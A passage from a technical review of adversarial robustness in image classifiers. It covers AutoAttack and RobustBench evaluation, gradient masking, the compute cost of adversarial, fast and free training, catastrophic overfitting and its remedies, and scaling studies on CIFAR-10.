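| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 29.4% |
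| Restricted hidden space | 32.3% | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Adversarial interpolation scored more than 10 points higher than early-stopped adversarial training in the original figures. Under AutoAttack it scores 17 points lower, and also below Mądry and colleagues' original network, which scores 44.0%. Its measured accuracy depends mostly on the attack's loss function and target labels. Accuracy under APGD is 71.4% with cross-entropy, 49.4% with DLR and five random starts, and 37.5% when DLR targets nine wrong labels in turn. The other attacks in AutoAttack lower it by only about one more point.

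For ordinary adversarial training, the correction is smaller but can still change a close comparison. For example, early-stopped training's lead over TRADES shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.3.

A fixed test stops authors from choosing, even by accident, the step size or loss at which their own defence looks best. The random seed hardly matters either. Croce and colleagues evaluated each of four networks four times and found standard deviations of at most 0.02 points. However, AutoAttack does not fix the radius, which still varies slightly between papers.

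### Gradient masking and the re-evaluations

Gradient masking happens when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker while harmful perturbations still exist. For example, a layer that rounds pixel values to multiples of 16 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because small changes to its input usually leave its output the same. But a small change can still push a value near a rounding boundary to the next multiple.

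The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three types of defence that cause masking, known as obfuscated gradients. Some shatter the gradient, as rounding does. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes with every run. Others repeatedly feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper presents techniques to overcome each type of obfuscation. It recommends tailoring attacks to the defence and scoring each image by its worst result across all attacks.

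Many later papers followed the first recommendation, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose authors had already tried to adapt their attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence.

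Scores can fall sharply under AutoAttack when masking is involved. Croce and Hein ran a modified version that averages the gradient over 20 runs in nine tests of randomised defences. Robust accuracy dropped by more than 10 points in seven of them, including one where it fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

### Signs of a failing attack

A gradient-based attack has more information than one that uses only the network's outputs, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack, which uses only outputs, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues added this check after Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence by more than 10 points.

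*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2021) classifies the ways in which gradient-based attacks fail, including two new ones that affect many popular implementations and past evaluations. It introduces six automatic indicators to detect these failures and a protocol that matches each failure to a fix. Pintor et al. tested the approach on more than 15 models in three application areas. Because the indicators track the attack's optimisation process rather than its final score, they can reveal a faulty attack even when the robust accuracy looks plausible.

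Such checks can reveal a faulty evaluation, but they cannot prove that an evaluation is sound. Researchers had begun to treat five common symptoms of gradient masking as a complete test, and to conclude that a defence without them was robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five symptoms do not cover every case of masking.

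### RobustBench's rules and its leaders in 2026

RobustBench avoids much of this difficulty by restricting which models may enter. A model must have gradients that are not generally zero, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules roughly match the three types of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could steer research away from the excluded defences, but say that no standard test evaluates those defences reliably.

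Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the maintainers test themselves. They may temporarily list a model without this copy as unverified. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy.

In early April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel ranks models only by their AutoAttack score, which puts a modified version of this network first, at 75.28%. The modification, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its mean. This can flatten the gradient, so RobustBench also lists results from APGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation.

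| Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The three networks modified with MeanSparse score 1 to 2 points higher than the originals under AutoAttack but lower under the adapted attack, so no evidence remains that MeanSparse improves their robustness.

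On ImageNet, a MeanSparse model based on a Swin-L transformer also has the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's collection, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. The CIFAR results suggest that this robust accuracy may be a few points too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a result 11.4 points above the previous ImageNet record, which would be well above 62%, but none of Bunzel's 30 entries is that strong.

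Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Later defences may be better than the current leaders.

### A fixed test as a target

MeanSparse also illustrates the main objection to a fixed test, that defences can overfit to it. Even honest researchers who try many designs and publish those with the best AutoAttack scores will sometimes select one that hinders AutoAttack without making the network more robust. Attacks can overfit too. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers have tested so many attacks on the same two networks, one by Mądry and colleagues and the other by Zhang and colleagues, that the best attacks on Mądry's network differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

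The leaderboard gives a rough measure of how often AutoAttack overestimates robustness. Of its 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, 16 have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score, but the difference exceeds half a percentage point for only four. These are the two MeanSparse networks, k-winners-take-all and a defence that adds a neural differential equation to an existing network. This last defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but perturbations computed on the original network reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

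All four models add an unusual component to the network, while the scores of conventional adversarially trained networks barely change. This supports using AutoAttack to compare training settings, where the architecture is ordinary. However, the count of four is probably too low, because many of the other models may never have faced a serious adapted attack.

Evaluators usually make up for the limits of a fixed test by adapting the attack to the defence, but this brings back the choices that a fixed test removes. A weak adapted attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, just as a weak PGD test does. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had been tested with weak adapted attacks. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench follows this approach by running AutoAttack on every model and inviting outsiders to submit results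 from stronger attacks.

A program can also assemble the test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which searches for an effective combination of attacks instead of using AutoAttack's fixed four. This may produce a stronger or faster standard test. But AutoAE builds its combinations from the attacks in AutoAttack, so it could still fail against a defence that only a new kind of attack can break.

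### Computing time

A common PGD test runs 20 steps on each image, while an image that survives AutoAttack goes through 1,000 APGD steps, up to 900 FAB steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries. Robust networks take longer to evaluate because more of their images reach the later attacks. Croce and colleagues timed four evaluations on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU.

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Network | Robust accuracy | Time |
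|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.8% | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.8% | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.8% | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 25.3% | 1.6 hours |

The ImageNet time is short partly because RobustBench uses only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Using this subset adds a standard error of about 0.6 points to the ResNet-18's score. If the time is proportional to the number of floating-point operations, a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 would take about 87 hours.

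Most research groups can run one evaluation, but a search over training settings needs many. Testing 50 versions of the WideResNet-28-10 at 11.8 hours each would take about 25 days on one V100, which helps explain why many searches rely on PGD. Croce and colleagues also used a shorter test, with DLR, three target labels and 20 steps for each. Its results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. The shorter test is accurate enough to detect the effect of weight decay, but not to rank settings whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

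There is no standard figure for the effort an adapted attack takes, because most of it is the time researchers need to understand the defence and design a test for it.

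## What adversarial training costs and what cheaper versions risk

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image in every epoch, and that attack usually accounts for most of the computation. It is weaker than AutoAttack, which runs only once, on the finished network.

### Counting the passes

Take the cost of one forward pass as 1 unit. A backward pass costs about 2, because each layer has to compute two gradients, one for its weights and one for its inputs, and each takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An ordinary training step therefore costs 3 units. A PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass, so an attack with K steps costs 3K. The weight update on the attacked images costs another 3:

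3K + 3 = 3(K + 1)

Training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten steps, it takes 33 units instead of 3, or 11 times as much, and with one step it takes twice as much.

But the attack needs only the gradient with respect to the pixels. A program that skips the weight gradients during the attack uses 2 units of computation per attack step, or 2K + 3 in total for K steps. With ten steps, adversarial training then takes 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, instead of 11 times.

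*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) report timings that can be used to check these estimates. The table compares the estimates with the measured ratios. For the two ResNets, the baseline is a method that, like ordinary training, makes one forward and one backward pass per step.

| Dataset and network | Attack steps | Estimate, all gradients | Estimate, pixel gradients only | Measured |
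|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

Only the ImageNet ratio lies clearly outside the two estimates, and Shafahi and colleagues do not explain the excess.

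Mendes and colleagues report an overhead of up to seven times, well below the K + 1 = 21 expected for the 20 attack steps they used at most. The difference arises partly because many of their runs were only partly adversarial. If a share p of the epochs includes adversarial examples, and these make up a share q of each batch in those epochs, the factor is 1 + Kpq. With 20 steps and both shares at one half, the factor is 6.

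But some of their runs attacked every image in every epoch, and those should have taken 21 times as long. Time spent outside the network, such as loading images, may explain why they took less. If that time was 2.3 times the computation time of an ordinary step, the ratio would be (2.3 + 21)/(2.3 + 1), or about 7. The same assumption predicts that replacing 20 attack steps with one, five or ten saves 82%, 64% or 43% of the time. On ImageNet, Mendes and colleagues measured maximum savings of about 83%, 66% and 47%, which fit this explanation fairly well, though they don't discuss it. If it is right, the overhead may be different on a machine that loads data faster.

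### Schedule, network size, averaging and data

Other factors often affect training time more than the number of attack steps does. Wong and colleagues ran Mądry and colleagues' public code on their own hardware, where 205 epochs with seven attack steps took 4,966 minutes, or 83 hours. They then trained a smaller network, also with seven attack steps, and reached 45% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD in 17.5 minutes, which is 284 times faster. Training for 10 epochs instead of 205 accounted for a factor of about 20, and a learning rate that rises and then falls made this shorter schedule possible. The smaller network and 16-bit arithmetic made each epoch 14 times faster. The shortest schedule did lose some robustness, since a longer run of 69 minutes reached 50.7% robust accuracy.

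Larger networks need more compute for every pass, including the passes inside the attack. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues on ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-101 took 1.7 times as long to train as a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-152 took 2.4 times as long. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 31.8% for the ResNet-50, 34.3% for the ResNet-101 and 36.0% for the ResNet-152.

Training on synthetic data can require far more computation. For the network that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, a single pass over its 300 million synthetic images takes as many training steps as 6,000 epochs on the original 50,000 images. Generating the synthetic images takes additional computation.

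Weight averaging, by contrast, costs almost nothing. After every step, the program updates a running average of the weights:

w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

For a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights, this takes about 0.1 billion operations. An ordinary training step on 128 images takes about 4,000 billion.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%. The figures come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Pan and Xin Yao, which trains over twenty methods with the same network and standardised settings. However, Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% with a ResNet-18 and no averaging, so some of the six-point gain may reflect settings that worked poorly without averaging.

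These factors multiply. With a ten-step attack, a network seven times as large and twice as many training images processed, training takes 11 × 7 × 2 = 154 times the original computation.

### The first robust ImageNet classifiers

Because ImageNet is much bigger than CIFAR-10, early attempts to train robust classifiers on it needed large computing clusters. Shafahi and colleagues summarise three of them. Kurakin and colleagues (2016) trained their network against a one-step attack, which doubles the computation needed for training, but an iterative attack completely defeated its defence. Kannan and colleagues (2018) trained against ten-step attacks on 53 P100 data-centre GPUs. Xie and colleagues (2019) used 30-step attacks and batches of 4,096 images on 128 V100 GPUs.

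Shafahi and colleagues put the computation at 11 times that of ordinary training for Kannan's group and 31 times for Xie's. Both numbers are exactly K + 1, so they were probably calculated rather than timed. Neither number gives the length of the runs, and the total computation can't be worked out from the number of GPUs alone.

The two later projects used targeted attacks, which are easier to defend against because the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label. Even so, Kannan and colleagues' baseline network scored only 3.1% under a 20-step targeted attack at 16/255. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 scored 35.8% under targeted PGD with many steps.

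### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' method, called free adversarial training, avoids the separate passes for the attack. One backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together, and ordinary training throws the second one away. The method works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
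3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Move every entry of δ by the full radius in the direction of the second gradient, and clip it to the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch until it has been through m rounds, then move on to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

If the radius is 8 and the perturbation starts at 0, a positive gradient moves a pixel value of 120 to 128. A negative gradient then returns it to 120, and another moves it to 112. The weights change between these moves, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network, whereas PGD attacks a fixed one.

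Free adversarial training repeats each batch m times, so it divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of training steps the same. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The resulting network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-trained network.

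The number of repeats m is a new hyperparameter whose best value depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 33.9% at m = 2 to 46.8% at m = 8. On ImageNet at 2/255, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 36.3% at m = 2, 43.4% at m = 4 and 40.0% at m = 8. Each ImageNet run with a ResNet-50 took under 50 hours on four P100s.

At the larger radius of 4/255, the free ResNet-50 scored 31.8%, compared with 36.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with two-step PGD. The free ResNet-152 scored 36.0%. It took 2.4 times as long to train as the free ResNet-50, but still about 30% less time than the two-step PGD model. But users then have to run the larger network for every prediction.

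### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues returned to the one-step attack FGSM, which researchers had dismissed because networks trained on it failed against PGD. Their one change was to start the step from a random point inside the radius. They recommend a step of 1.25 times the radius, or 10 pixel levels for a radius of 8. If a pixel's original value is 120 and its random start is 125, an upward step gives 135, which clipping reduces to 128, and a downward step gives 115.

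Each step takes twice as much computation as an ordinary training step, but the method needs few epochs. The next table shows how long three methods took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. All three used the faster schedule and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with seven steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 minutes |
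| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 minutes |
| Fast, one random-start step | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 minutes |

The paper's abstract compares its training time of 6 minutes with 10 hours for free adversarial training. Most of that gap comes from differences in schedule, network and arithmetic. Under equal conditions, the one-step attack is a little under three times as fast as either alternative.

On ImageNet, fast training of a ResNet-50 took 12 hours on four of these cards and reached 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Free training on the same machine took 52 hours, or 39 with 16-bit arithmetic, and reached 43.3% and 31.1%.

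Wong and colleagues conclude that their fast training method can be just as effective as PGD training. Their best evidence comes from MNIST, where they used exact verification on small networks. At a radius of 0.1, they certified 96.8% of images after fast training and 96.7% after PGD training. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where, with longer schedules, fast training reached 46.1% robust accuracy and seven-step PGD training reached 50.7%.

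The retest by Pang and colleagues found a wider gap on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. Under AutoAttack, fast training scored between 43.0% and 44.5%, depending on the settings, and free training between 44.2% and 45.9%. PGD training scored 52.2% with the same weight decay as the better fast and free runs. The fast networks trained for 15 epochs, each taking twice as much computation as an epoch of non-adversarial training. The PGD network trained for 110 epochs, each taking 11 times as much. PGD training thus used about 40 times as much computation as fast training to gain about 8 points. Some of that gain may come from the stronger attack and some from the longer schedule, but their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

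### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast training can also fail in a way that ordinary PGD training at the usual radius does not. Partway through a run, robust accuracy under PGD can drop to nearly zero within an epoch, while accuracy under the one-step training attack rises sharply. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

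In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

FGSM assumes that the loss is close to a straight line within the radius, and the collapse happens when that stops being true. Suppose the loss depends on the change δ to one pixel as

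loss = 2 + δ(6 − δ)/9

The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel up by the full 8 levels, where the loss is only 0.2. The maximum loss is 3, at δ = 3. An attack with steps of 1 level would find it, but one-step training never evaluates the loss there. The network can therefore lower its training loss by curving the loss surface, without becoming any more robust.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. It is 1 when the loss is linear. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with one layer and four filters, so it does not require a large network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

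Later papers describe the same collapse in other ways. In the example above, FGSM lowers the loss from 2 to 0.2, although it is supposed to raise it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the perturbation as a trigger that the network has learned to recognise, as in a backdoor attack. These accounts are compatible with one another and with a loss that bends sharply.

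Pan saved the weights every 25 to 100 batches to see the collapse in more detail. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then measured the training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, although robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back.

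Weak attacks miss the collapse too. Under three-step PGD, the measured accuracy of the failing network rose to 86%.

### Radius, step size and schedule

Whether a run collapses depends heavily on the attack settings. The next table shows results from Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
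| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The best step size on this list is close to one that makes the defence fail, and the failed network has the higher clean accuracy. Stopping training before the defence fails preserves some robustness (40.4% in the last case), but clean accuracy is then only 70.9%.

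Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because it makes the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the edge of the allowed range, so that each pixel value changed by exactly 8 levels up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the lack of variety did no harm. They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, which keeps it in the region where the loss is nearly straight. For a radius ε and a step size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

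√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8, a step of 10 gives 7.1 levels and a step of 16 gives 8, the same as plain FGSM. The formula therefore matches the pattern in the table. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start scored 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

The radius matters in a similar way. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger radii.

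*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that random-start training already fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network and number of epochs. The two results conflict, possibly because 8/255 is close to the limit. Pan's results support this explanation, because random-start training at 8/255 averaged 43.1% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between seeds.

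Wong and colleagues warn that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs also make collapse more likely. The pattern may not carry over to other datasets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with several seeds.

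### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

Here η is random noise within the radius and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the loss nearly linear, so one step remains a good attack. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at a radius of 32/255 and in runs of 200 epochs. However, training has to differentiate through the gradients in the penalty, so it takes about three times as long as FGSM training. FGSM training already takes twice as long as ordinary training, so GradAlign takes about six times as long as ordinary training, the same as PGD with five steps.

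De Jorge and colleagues found a remedy that avoids this extra computation. In random-start training, clipping can remove most of the attack step. If the noise moves a pixel value from 120 to 127 and the step adds 10, clipping to 128 keeps only 1 level of that step. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to twice the radius, then takes a full step without clipping. A value of 120 might move to 131 and then to 139, well outside the radius that the finished network has to withstand. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the computation.

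This success is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter perturbations prevent the collapse. If the noise and the gradient are unrelated, the root-mean-square perturbation under N-FGSM is about 12 levels, compared with 7 for random-start training. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface still stayed smooth, much as it does with GradAlign. The amount of noise is a critical setting, because too little brings the collapse back.

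Researchers have kept proposing remedies. *SORA* (2026) describes a 2025 method that chooses the step size for each image from the similarity between the noise and the gradient, and proposes its own attack that accounts for the curvature of the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* uses an approach called AAER, which penalises abnormal adversarial examples, and reports that it eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation.

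Pan's remedy uses the running average of the weights. With a decay of 0.9995, the weights from 75 collapsed batches make up less than 4% of the average, so the average stays robust for a while. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If that accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the weights with the average. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

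The next table shows some of Pan's AutoAttack results at 8/255, with standard deviations across seeds. The benchmark keeps a running average for fast methods too, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD training with averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
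| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| N-AAER, a version of AAER | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |

Pan's method matches averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass fast methods. The results for N-AAER on Tiny ImageNet vary by more than their average, so at least one run must have failed.

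The comparison somewhat favours Pan's method, because Pan tuned its penalty weights for each dataset while the rival results come from a benchmark with standardised settings. This tuning matters a great deal, since the weight that works best on CIFAR-10 gives only 11.2% on CIFAR-100.

The evidence for the reset is also thin. It was needed in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none on the other datasets. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset is also highly sensitive to its own threshold. In the run that needed it, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while 10 points triggered the reset one epoch too late and led to 7.9%.

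### Does cheaper training make results more sensitive?

The cheaper methods appear less sensitive than PGD training to ordinary settings, although these failures suggest the opposite. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the higher weight decay helped fast and free training by little more than a point, far less than it helped PGD training. Label smoothing and the batch normalisation mode changed the scores of the two cheaper methods by less than half a point. Weight decay may have had a small effect because the cheaper methods use shorter schedules, which gave the networks less time to overfit.

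Changing the attack settings, however, can remove all robustness in one-step training, as when the radius rises from 9/255 to 10/255 or the step size from 10/255 to 16/255. Pan found that, near such a limit, adding code to take measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed, because it altered the sequence of random numbers. Not every method that needs less computation is this fragile. Free training's results varied by only 0.17 points between seeds on CIFAR-10, about as little as PGD's.

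One-step training can take less computation than ten-step PGD even when it fails often. If half of all runs collapsed, a usable network would take two runs on average, or four times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 11 times for ten-step PGD. Checking for a collapse with a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images takes only about a tenth as much computation as an epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10. However, the check can miss a collapse. Pan reports one run in which accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images although the network had lost its robustness on the test images.

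## Scaling studies: how much robustness more compute buys

Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for every training step, so it matters how much robustness improves with more compute. Two studies trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its training compute, parameter count or amount of training data. Both laws show steeply diminishing returns, but their predictions for the same amount of compute differ by about nine percentage points.

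### A grid of 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues varied six choices. The options multiply to exactly the 320 networks they trained, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| WideResNet size | 28-10, 34-10, 34-20, 70-16 |
| Activation function | ReLU, GELU (a smoother alternative) |
| Loss | Plain adversarial training, TRADES |
| PGD steps in training | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 |
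| Schedule | 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging |
| Training images | CIFAR-10 alone, or with 1 million synthetic images |

They divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a curve to these winners:

accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

The curve explains 76% of the variation between the winners (R² = 0.76). The unit of compute is not stated, but it is probably the teraFLOP (a trillion FLOPs). The largest configuration, a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES, takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 55 million teraFLOPs. For this configuration the formula gives 60.8% if compute is in teraFLOPs and 80% if it is in FLOPs, and the best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%.

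The choice of unit doesn't affect how much accuracy extra compute adds. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, about 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. The exponent is given to only two decimal places, so its true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the gain from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute with an exponent of 0.01, and about 29,000 times with 0.015.

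Emissions grow almost in proportion to compute. The fitted exponent is 0.95, so ten times the compute produces about nine times the carbon dioxide. To estimate electricity use, Debenedetti and colleagues repeatedly read each GPU's power draw during training and multiplied the average by the training time and the number of GPUs. They multiplied the result by 1.58, the global average for data centres in 2018, to cover cooling and other overheads. They assumed that each kilowatt-hour cost $0.12 and emitted 566.3 grams of CO₂.

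The longest runs took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. If each GPU drew 250 watts, such a run would use about 610 kilowatt-hours with overheads, cost $73 in electricity and emit about 340 kg of CO₂. The fitted emissions formula, 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ × FLOPs^0.95, gives about 160 kg for the largest configuration if the units are teraFLOPs and kilograms. The two estimates have the same order of magnitude, which supports the guess about units. Electricity is a minor expense compared with the use of four data-centre GPUs for over two weeks.

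To find out which choices mattered most, Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a regression model to 70% of the runs. The model predicted the accuracy of the other runs well from their settings alone, and its most useful inputs were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging when networks were trained without synthetic data. Adding synthetic data made these choices matter less and network size matter more. The networks with weight averaging also trained four times as long, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of longer training.

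Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that such a model could predict the robustness of a recipe without training it, but this probably works only for recipes that recombine the same options. Learning rate and weight decay were not among the six choices, although weight decay alone can change AutoAttack accuracy by more than the gain the law predicts from a thousandfold increase in compute.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a leading recipe by Gowal and colleagues (2021) in one configuration, but reached only 59.92% accuracy, compared with the published 63.58%, even after carefully checking the code and settings. They conclude that such methods may be brittle, meaning that small changes in the training setup undo part of the gain. They wrote their training code from scratch, so an unnoticed difference in the code could also explain the gap.

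### Better images at the same compute

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, gained far more robustness from a similar training method by improving the synthetic images. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step. Earlier record holders had used a diffusion model called DDPM. Wang and colleagues switched to the newer EDM and kept almost the same training pipeline.

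| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million from EDM | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

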